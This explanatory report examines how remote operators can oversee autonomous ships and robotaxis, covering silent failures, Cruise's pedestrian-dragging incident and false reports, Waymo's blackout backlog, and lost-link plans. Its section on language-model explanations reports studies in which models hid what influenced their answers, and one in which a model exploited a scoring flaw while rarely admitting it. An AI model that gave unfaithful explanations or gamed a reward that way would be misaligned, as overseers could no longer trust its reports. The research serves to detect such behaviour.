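| A drifting sensor | Comparison with a different kind of sensor | A drift that affects both |
| A scene unlike the training data | Comparison with normal images | A small hazard in a normal-looking scene |

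A system can't fully determine whether it is inside its design domain without detecting its own faults, because the domain covers internal conditions as well as external ones. Some faults leave no trace in the readings, so no system can satisfy the clause in every case. Hitomi's software checked its own state but produced an incorrect result.

Learned software also has no exact boundary to check against. IMO wants software to have an explicit and well-defined design domain, but Christensen and colleagues point out that the range of situations a learned model can handle is implicit in its training data. A company can write down that its ferry may sail in winds of up to 20 knots and visibility above one mile, but it can't list every kind of flag, buoy and piece of debris that its camera software will recognise.

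One chapter of the Code offers a better approach. The system that monitors a ship's stability should be continuously supervised by an independent function or person able to detect failures and poor performance. IMO doesn't extend this to every autonomous system, but it would be worth doing so for any whose silent failure could sink the ship or kill someone.

Flag states could also read the general clause as requiring evidence. For each limit of the design domain, the designer would state which measurement detects a breach, how often it misses one and how long detection takes. If no measurement can detect a breach, the designer would have to widen the safety margin or arrange an outside check. The Code's approval process would support this, because the test plan should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs and the system's reaction to faults. But IMO doesn't specify how many faults to test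 or what share the ship must detect.

### How rare is rare enough?

A fleet's rate of silent failures depends on how often parts fail and on the share of failures that the software detects. If a part fails every $M$ hours on average, and software detects a share $c$ of those failures, then the average time between silent failures is

$$\frac{M}{1 - c}$$

Suppose each ship has a failure every 500 hours and its software detects 99% of failures. Each ship would then have an undetected failure once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years at sea. A fleet of 100 such ships would have one about every three weeks.

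A company can't measure this rate by counting alarms, because a silent failure doesn't produce one. Years without an accident are also weak evidence, since a failed spare may do no harm until the ship needs it. The company has to look for failures its software missed.

One way to test this is to introduce faults deliberately. As with human operators, showing that the software misses no more than 1% of them would take 299 detections in a row. The faults should be as varied as those at sea, and should include slow drifts, plausible wrong readings and errors in the settings for safe mode. But testers can introduce only the faults they think of, so this method probably overestimates how well the software copes with surprises.

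Inspections in port can help estimate how many faults the software misses. Suppose a fleet's software reports 90 real faults during a year of voyages. Inspectors who haven't seen those reports find 50 faults, 45 of which the software had reported. The software therefore detected 90% of the faults that inspectors found. If it detected the same share of all faults, the fleet had about 100, and the software missed about ten. The inspectors found five of those, which leaves about five that neither the software nor the inspectors found.

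With only 50 faults to compare, the software's true detection rate could be from about 79% to 96%. The method also assumes that faults the software has trouble detecting are no harder than others for the inspectors to find. Both may well miss an intermittent electrical fault, in which case the real number of silent failures is higher than the method estimates.

For learned software, reviewers could examine a random sample of the scenes in which the machine raised no alarm and requested no help. If they checked 30,000 scenes and found no dangerous mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 unflagged scenes contained such a mistake. The sample would need enough scenes at night, in bad weather and in unusual places to give a separate figure for each. Robotaxi companies drive enough miles to do this every week, and publishing the results would answer the main objection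 to letting a car decide when to request help.

How rare a failure must be also depends on how long it stays hidden. Suppose a ship's spare cooling pump fails silently once in 50,000 hours on average, and technicians test it only in port, every 90 days. A failure will go unnoticed for 45 days on average, so there is about a 2% chance that the spare is already broken when the main pump fails. If the crew instead runs the spare for a few minutes every week and checks the flow, the chance falls to less than 0.2%.

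## How far can operators rely on what the machine reports?

Running a spare pump every week shows whether it works, but a remote operator still learns the result from a message. That message can be misleading even if the pump's sensors work and nobody intends to deceive the operator.

### Four ways a report can mislead

A report can repeat a wrong estimate. Suppose the float in a ship's fuel tank sticks at 60%. The ship reports 60%, calculates its range from that figure and predicts its arrival time from the range. The operator gets three messages that agree only because they all depend on the stuck float. Hitomi's and DART's navigation errors spread in much the same way.

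A machine's report can omit something that nobody measured. If a ship has 200 alarms but none in its bow thruster room, its monitoring system can accurately report "no active alarms" while that room floods.

A machine's summary can hide detail. If a ship's health score is the average of 25 component scores, and one component has failed and scores zero while the other 24 score 100, the ship's score is 96, which looks healthy. Showing the lowest score beside the average would reveal the failure.

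The machine's report can also be out of date when it arrives. A ship at 12 knots covers four nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a 20-minute-old position may show it well clear of a shoal it has already reached.

Asking the ship to report again helps only if the first report was out of date. A new report would repeat the wrong fuel reading from the stuck float, so operators need a second way to measure the fuel. It would also leave out conditions in the thruster room until a sensor is installed there.

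### What the Cruise car's software got wrong

All these problems played a part after a collision involving a Cruise car in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, and the company then made omissions of its own. Cruise later published two reviews it had commissioned (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, using more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former employees and contractors. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the collision from the car's data, although much of its analysis is blacked out in the public copy.

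At about 9:29 p.m., a pedestrian crossed 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the path of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car was travelling at about 18 mph. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking as she landed to avoid her. It sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact and had barely slowed when it hit her. A human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

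Cruise's software then made the more serious error of recording a frontal impact as a side impact. It estimated which side of the car had been hit from the object's last tracked position, and this estimate helped determine what the car did after a collision. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that supplied this position could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but because the software recorded a side impact, the car pulled over to the edge of the road.

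| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car stopped, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | It started moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its traction control reacted to the resistance from her body |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggered an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It came to rest, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to pull over, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A message that every component was healthy would therefore have been true, but it wouldn't have helped anyone find out whether a person was under the car.

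Even the car's final stop resulted from a wrong diagnosis. According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel review, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg, which the software misclassified as a failed wheel-speed sensor. A technician who trusted that report would have replaced a working sensor.

The raw data contained the correct information. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

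### What the remote staff could see

Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, received a low-resolution video from the car, with sound, of the three seconds after the impact. The car started moving again after 1.83 seconds, so the clip showed little more than a second of the dragging at most. At 9:32 p.m., when the car had been stopped for minutes with the pedestrian trapped underneath, it sent a 14-second video that ended before the car pulled over and didn't show how she got there.

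In Cruise's own interviews, one assistant recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps" and another said the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) notes that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw. Cruise's chief operating officer wrote the next morning that the car had moved before the assistants connected, but two weeks later the company told regulators that they were connected while it moved.

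Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that the Cruise car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved. Events followed that order after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, the car stopped in its lane and a remote agent called 911, then later directed the car to the kerb.

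### What Cruise told regulators

For the first few hours, Cruise's staff gave incomplete accounts because the evidence they had received from the car was incomplete. Shortly after midnight, press officers drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They had seen only the short videos and didn't know that the car had moved again after stopping.

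At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues he had inferred from the remote assistance data that the car had driven on after stopping, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials later that day. The company, not the machine, was responsible for the omissions from then on. Press officers kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon.

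For the meetings, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and wait for questions. At the meeting with NHTSA, the video froze or went blank because of Wood's internet connection, and nobody mentioned the dragging. When an official asked whether the car's sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian, Wood said yes. The Autopian, a car news site, found a similar claim in Cruise's prepared answers, that the car "detected the pedestrian at all times". But Exponent's analysis showed that the software tracked her only intermittently before the impact and not at all afterwards.

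California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Cruise still disagree about which video the department saw. Two Cruise employees recalled Wood telling the DMV that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the term means only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee minimal risk. An official who heard the term would have had no reason to think a person was under the car. When the same video played properly for city officials that afternoon, they immediately asked why the car had moved with a woman under it.

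The written reports were incomplete too. NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both omitted the dragging. A paralegal who hadn't heard about the dragging prepared both, and no lawyer appears to have reviewed the second. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its next report, in early November, after pressure from its owner, General Motors.

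### Two failures, and separate penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless operations on 24 October. Its order cited both the car's unsafe response to a collision with a pedestrian and Cruise's failure to disclose the car's second movement. In November, Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still. The update did not address the company's failure to disclose.

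Cruise faced other penalties for the omissions. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. California's utilities commission opened its own case, in which Cruise offered to pay $75,000. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports a further $500,000 criminal fine. Under a three-year agreement, prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms, which include a safety compliance programme and annual reports. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

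In the criminal case, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That admission carries more weight than the internal review by Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed no regulators. The firm concluded in January 2024 that the evidence didn't establish any intent to mislead regulators, and it blamed poor leadership and the assumption that the video would be enough to explain what happened.

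### Explanations written by language models

Some newer machines can also explain their decisions in words. Christensen and colleagues' experimental ferry, for instance, uses a vision-language model to describe a hazard and choose a path. An operator may assume that the explanation is the reason for the choice.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the factors that produced the decision. A faithful explanation can still be false. If Cruise's car had reported "pulling over because of a side impact", the report would have accurately described how its software made the decision, even though the impact was frontal. Investigators would have found the report useful, but a remote assistant who believed it would have been wrong about the collision.

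*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

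At a disclosure rate of 25%, an explanation that doesn't mention a factor is weak evidence that the factor had no influence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that glare on the camera caused a ship to turn, and the model never blames glare wrongly. If its explanation doesn't mention glare, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75}{0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80} \approx 16\%$$

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting hints and found much lower rates of unfaithfulness. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, for example, then swapped the two and asked again. Some models answered yes both times and argued coherently for each answer. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself this way in 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in 0.04%. But this method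 detects an unfaithful explanation only if it leads to a contradiction, so the true rates could be higher.

More encouragingly, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models have trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. Planning a repair to a ship's cooling system might require written steps, but choosing between two paths round a buoy probably doesn't.

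All these experiments used text, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to a vehicle. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) studied driving directly. The team trained vision-language models to write out their reasoning and then plan a car's path. Removing the reasoning made little difference to the quality of the plans, while removing information about the car's own motion and route made them much worse, so the written reasoning seemed to be mostly a by-product. The test used recorded driving data and models the team had trained, so it doesn't show that every driving model behaves this way, but it suggests that the problem extends beyond text.

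A company could test its system's explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the model's explanation for the ferry's turn is a diver's flag, engineers can delete the flag from the image and run the model again. If the path stays the same, the flag probably wasn't the deciding factor. Until a company has done this for many scenes, operators should use the explanation as a suggestion of what to check, not as evidence that the decision was sound.

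### Raw data beside each summary

Showing raw data beside a summary lets an operator catch a wrong estimate if they look at the right data in time. Within minutes of the collision, Cruise had remote assistance data that showed the second movement, but more than six hours passed before Wood pointed it out. The 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

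The display should therefore show the raw data most likely to contradict the summary. For example, it could show video from the front and side cameras beside the summary "side impact, pulling over" and prompt the assistant to check whether anyone is near or under the car. Several seconds of that video would be more useful than the car's complete records nine hours later.

### Logs that reveal tampering

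A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect whether someone has changed a record. Software gives each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry and the previous code:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, m_n)$$

Here $m_n$ is the new entry and $H$ is a function whose output changes unpredictably if anything in its input changes. If someone edits entry 50, its code and every later code will no longer match. The company could recalculate them all, so the machine should regularly send its latest code to someone outside the company, such as a regulator. Anyone can then compare the log with the outside copy.

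Such a log shows that nobody has altered the record since it was logged, but not that the record was accurate. It would have securely stored the Cruise car's mistaken report of a side impact.

A second copy of the records also helps if the machine sinks or burns. A draft clause in the paper by IACS and its co-sponsors called for a ship to store the times of degraded operation and fallback responses both on board and at the operations centre. They proposed removing the clause because they thought other parts of the draft MASS Code covered it.

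Companies should log what people see as well as what the machine does. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer but couldn't prove which video he had played for the DMV. The company's incident database recorded who opened it but not which photographs they viewed. A log of what appeared on each screen, and when, would have shown both. It would also supply the evidence da Luz wants on whether a remote operator had a realistic chance to intervene.

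### Test faults

A test fault is a known abnormal condition that engineers introduce to check whether the correct report reaches the operator. A technician who warms a temperature sensor by 20 degrees tests everything from the sensor to the operator. Typing a false temperature into the operator's display is easier but tests only the operator, so an operations centre that uses only this test could miss a broken sensor cable, even if its operators are excellent.

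A short run of successes proves little here too. Even if a weekly test succeeded every time for a year, the failure rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. Technicians should run the tests when a wrong response can't hurt anyone, and label them in the log afterwards so that nobody mistakes them for real faults.

Engineers can also use test faults to check how software interprets an unusual event. Cruise's recall notice describes the dangerous case as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. They could place a dummy there in several positions, including one with a leg raised towards the next lane, and check whether the car reports a frontal impact and stays still.

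### Comparison with outside records

Evidence from outside the car could have corrected Cruise's account within about an hour. A contractor who reached the scene that night saw blood on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photographs and videos. But he was told to bring his phone to Cruise's premises instead of uploading them as usual, and they did not reach the database until 2:23 a.m.

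One of Cruise's engineers also pointed out that anyone could deduce the second movement by comparing video from before the impact with social media footage of where the car ended up. This comparison requires no access to the software. After any collision, operators could routinely do a similar check by asking someone at the scene where the machine first stopped and whether it moved again.

Outside records also help check what companies claim about their machines over time. For example, when robotaxi companies won't disclose how often assistants intervene, outsiders have to estimate it from the stops that California requires the companies to report.

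### What to accept, check and inspect

How much evidence an operator needs depends on what happens if the report is wrong. Suppose injuring someone would be 10,000 times as bad as keeping a car stationary for another ten minutes. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000, and one automated estimate will rarely justify that much confidence. An operator needs much less evidence to take a precaution that would do little harm if the report were wrong.

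The following ranking is a synthesis of the evidence on ships, cars and spacecraft, not a rule from any regulator or standard:

| How far to rely on the report | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it on the machine's word | A request for help, an alarm that calls for a cheap precaution, or a recent routine reading that would do no harm if wrong | Respond, and check the cause afterwards |
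| Get a second source | A position near rocks or traffic, an "all clear" before a risky action, the diagnosis of a fault, or a written explanation of a decision | Compare it with a different type of sensor, the relevant raw data or an outside observer |
| Inspect or physically test | Whether anyone is trapped after a collision, damage after a fire or grounding, or the condition of safety equipment that has been idle for months | Send someone to look, or run the equipment |

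The same message can belong in different rows, depending on what someone will do in response. "Engine stopped" is enough for an operator to start looking for a tug, but not for a technician to put a hand inside the engine. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a ship without power may drift onto rocks. Where nobody can inspect the machine, as with most spacecraft, operators should treat the unconfirmed report as one possibility and choose actions that would be safe even if it were wrong.

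By this ranking, the Cruise car was right to stop without asking anyone. Before it moved again, someone should have checked the left-side camera image, and if the image left any doubt, someone at the scene should have looked under the car.

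## What happens when help is slow, mistaken or out of reach?

Checking a camera image or looking under a car takes only a minute, but someone has to be free to do it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent more requests for help than its agents could answer. Three weeks later, a Waymo car in Austin requested help and got a wrong answer within moments.

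### The San Francisco power cut

Traffic lights began to go dark at about noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sends a human agent a request to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

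The checks caused little trouble for the first few hours. According to Waymo's account to California's utilities commission, requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park cars or return them to the depot. It had already begun returning cars at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities.

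Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both mistakenly report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the stops came from at most 829 cars, some of which stopped more than once. The count also includes stops in ordinary traffic. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of those signals without a two-minute wait.

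But a few cars in bad places did a lot of harm. SFCTA reports that at least three hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People who could see which cars were in the way struggled to reach the Waymo staff who could move them. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold.

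The blackout also knocked out cellular networks, and several outside experts at first suspected that the cars had probably lost contact with their agents, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections in its filing. Both could have contributed, but Waymo hasn't published data that would show how much each did.

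In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests two further possibilities. The cars may have rejected the advice they received, or the company may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents who answered requests in order of arrival could have told a car to go while another was still in front of it.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's later account supports him. The cars worked as designed, but Waymo had kept a rule that made many of them depend on the same 70 or so agents whenever traffic lights lost power.

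### How a short surge becomes a long wait

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose all 70 agents answer nothing but confirmation requests and take 30 seconds over each, so that together they answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 200 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait

$$\frac{600}{140} \approx 4.3 \text{ minutes}$$

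If requests then fall to 100 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by 40 a minute and clear it in another 15 minutes, so a ten-minute surge delays cars for 25 minutes in total.

If the surge in San Francisco had followed this example, the backlog would have reached 3,300 in the 55 minutes between the start of the surge and the suspension of service. That is more than Waymo's entire fleet at the time, so the real surge must have been smaller or less steady.

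Companies usually describe their response times on ordinary days, which are a poor guide to response times during a surge. The next table applies a standard queueing formula to the same 70 agents, assuming that requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, averaging 30 seconds.

| Requests a minute | Share of the agents' capacity | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 86% | Half a second |
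| 130 | 93% | 3 seconds |
| 139 | 99% | Nearly a minute |
| 200 | 143% | Over four minutes after ten minutes, and still rising |

A company whose agents are busy 93% of the time can truthfully report that cars wait a few seconds for help, but 8% more requests would start a backlog that keeps growing.

Smith warns that a poorly managed queue could make delays spiral. For example, a car waiting at a junction may block the car behind it, which then has to ask for help too. If each waiting car causes one extra request every 20 minutes, the backlog after ten minutes is about 780 instead of 600, and the wait is more than five and a half minutes. Cars that are already waiting send no new requests, so the backlog would eventually level off, but only once much of the fleet had stopped.

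At 200 requests a minute, a company needs 100 agents to stop the backlog growing, and 130 to clear a backlog of 600 within ten minutes. Waymo has changed some of its staffing but has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars have more context at dark signals and ask less often. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the example, halving the requests to 100 a minute would prevent the backlog without extra agents.

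This is a good remedy for power cuts, but an agent can't correct a misreading if the car no longer sends a query about it. It also works only for causes that Waymo has foreseen, and a map of the blackout wouldn't help cars stopped by a flood. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 18 November 2026 that several cars had caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

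### What officials asked for

San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The company's managers apologised and took responsibility for the communication gaps, but declined to say how long cars had obstructed traffic, how many agents Waymo had per operating car, or when it would be able to respond faster. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on agents in the Philippines during a local emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had made no difference, which is plausible, since the extra distance adds a fraction of a second to a wait of minutes.

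Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure they have a backup. She and Koopman say companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman also wants regulators to require proof that a company can handle an earthquake, which could damage roads and phone masts as well as traffic lights.

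California has since tightened its rules. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can order cars out of an area electronically, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the cars then have two minutes to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

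The 30-second limit covers phone calls, not requests from cars, but the two-minute limit indirectly affects both. A car that has to wait four minutes for an agent can't leave a fire scene within two minutes, so the company must either keep some agents free or build cars that can leave without advice.

Three days after those rules took effect, Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock at San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Lautier's *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco* reports that some of the cars ran out of battery in the traffic. The mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The requests included immediate removal of any car stuck in a traffic lane and live data for city departments on stopped cars.

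ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service from 23 November ahead of a forecast storm. Stopping early keeps a backlog from forming and clears the streets for ambulances. However, people who depend on robotaxis have to find another way to travel just as the weather gets worse.

### The wrong answer in Austin

More agents would not have prevented the incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it.

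At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on a road with two through-lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the Waymo car and passed the bus. The agent, who was in Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind the Waymo car did the same. Nobody was hurt.

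The car was right to be cautious, but the agent's answer led it to drop that caution. The agent worked in the United States, so keeping all agents in the country wouldn't have prevented this mistake. NTSB hasn't explained why the agent said no. The agent may have been misled by the four drivers who had just passed the bus as if it weren't loading. The question may also have been confusing because it asked two things at once. Someone who wasn't sure that the lights were on might answer "no" even though the vehicle was obviously a school bus. Separate questions about the bus, the lights and the stop arms would be harder to misunderstand.

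The car could also have given the answer less weight. Suppose its software had put the chance that the bus was loading at 80%, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the bus is loading is still

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

That is far too high for a car to drive past a place where children may be crossing. If a second agent also said no, and the two made mistakes independently, it would fall to about 1%. In practice both would see the same video, so the second answer would help less.

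Designers could therefore treat advice to wait differently from advice to go. A car can accept advice to wait from anyone, because a mistake usually causes only a short delay. It should require stronger evidence before accepting advice to go if it has stopped for something that could get a person killed. For a school bus, the car could stay where it is until its cameras show that the bus's stop arms have folded back, or ask a second agent if they stay out unusually long.

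This rule suits rare situations that end by themselves, but it would work badly for dark traffic signals during a blackout. If two agents had to approve every car, the 70 agents in the earlier example could handle only 70 requests a minute instead of 140, and the backlog would grow more than twice as fast.

Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. Its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the problem to a software release from August 2025. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and set off again to make room. Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November. The update stops cars from setting off for this reason, but they can still do so if an agent mistakenly tells them that there is no active school bus.

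NTSB has not announced a probable cause, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA also plans to determine what caused those later incidents, so it may establish how many involved an agent. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

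Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). If it had agreed, the company would have lost a few hours of business a day in small areas, and children would have been protected from both faulty software and agents' mistakes.

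### Losing the link

Sometimes the link between the machine and the operations centre fails, so no answer can arrive. The machine then has to detect the loss and follow a plan that people made in advance.

An uncrewed vehicle detects a lost link with a timeout, the longest silence it accepts before it treats the link as lost. Suppose a ship's link drops out 20 times an hour, for one second on average, and the gap lengths follow an exponential distribution. A five-second timeout would then trigger the lost-link plan by mistake about once every seven hours, and a ten-second timeout about once every 46 days. Real links also have long gaps, for example when a bridge or a cliff blocks the signal, so designers should measure the gaps on the actual route.

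The risk of a longer timeout depends on the vehicle's speed and on who is steering. In those five extra seconds, a ship at 12 knots travels 31 metres, which hardly matters in open water, but a car at 35 mph travels 78 metres. If a remote driver is steering the car, it can't continue for one second without commands, so its timeout has to be a fraction of a second. If the car drives itself and a remote operator only advises it, it can carry on without a link until it next needs help.

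Once the timeout has passed, the machine usually has four options:

| Response | Where it works | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue on the planned route | A ship in open ocean, or a car on a road it can handle without advice | A ship nearing a crowded harbour, or a car heading into a flood |
| Stop | A car at the kerb, or a ship at anchor in shallow water | A car on a railway crossing, or a ship adrift near rocks |
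| Hold position | A ship with working thrusters, or a small drone that can hover | Anywhere the machine will run out of power before contact returns |
| Return | An aircraft with enough fuel and a clear route home | A machine that would have to cross bad weather or heavy traffic again |

A winged aircraft can't stop in the air and can circle only while it has fuel, so its plan for losing contact normally ends with a landing at a particular place. The route also has to be predictable, because air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft out of the way only if they know where it will go. At sea, a predictable route lets the operations centre estimate the ship's position and warn nearby vessels by radio.

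The MASS Code leaves designers to choose fallback states that suit the ship and its surroundings. They can check whether each state will stay safe for longer than help takes to arrive. For example, a ship without power that is drifting at two knots towards rocks six nautical miles away will reach them in three hours. If the nearest tug can arrive in two hours, drifting is an acceptable temporary state, but if the tug would take four, the ship must be able to anchor or keep some propulsion.

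Stopping a car protects its passengers better than it protects everyone else. A robotaxi stationary at a junction is unlikely to crash into anything, but it can still hold up an ambulance. Other drivers can usually get round one stopped car, but a hundred stopping together can close a district. A common-cause failure may well stop a whole fleet at once, since a single blackout can knock out traffic signals, overload the remote agents and cut the phone network.

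Smith has argued for four years that SAE should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs at level 3 of SAE's scale, where a person must be ready to take over, instead of level 4, where the machine must reach safety by itself. Robotaxi companies claim level 4, so such a standard would give them a strong reason to build cars that can clear a junction without help.

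Plans should also cover what the machine does when contact returns. A command to turn left may be correct when an operator sends it but dangerous if it arrives ten minutes later. The machine should therefore reject old commands, report its position and condition, and wait for an operator to confirm that they have control.

### The Predator that could not climb

On 25 April 2006, an uncrewed Predator B patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had frozen, so the pilot switched control to a second console, which the crew had been using for the camera. The switch turned that console's camera lever into an engine control. The checklist called for matching the levers on the two consoles before switching, but the pilot was in a hurry and didn't do this. The lever's position cut off the engine's fuel.

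The crew could see that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. They shut down the ground transmitter to start the lost-link procedure, which should have made the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and fly a preplanned route until they regained contact. Without engine power, it couldn't climb. It sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna, and the crew never regained contact. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

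Federal investigators blamed the missed checklist, but the accident also shows a weakness in many lost-link plans. The procedure was designed for an aircraft that had lost its link but was otherwise working. A machine is more likely to lose its link when something else has gone wrong, because an electrical fault or a fire can disable the radio as well as the engine. Designers should test these plans with other faults present. The machine should also check that it can carry out the plan, and have a second one, such as gliding to an empty area, in case it can't.

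### Tests that would settle a staffing level

A ratio of cars to agents can't show whether a company has enough staff. Waymo plans to grow from about 3,000 cars to 20,000. If it kept 43 cars per agent, it would have about 467 agents, who could answer 933 requests a minute. If the surge in the earlier example grew in proportion to the fleet, the cars would send 1,333 requests a minute. After ten minutes, a new request would still wait 4.3 minutes, but 4,000 cars would be standing still instead of 600.

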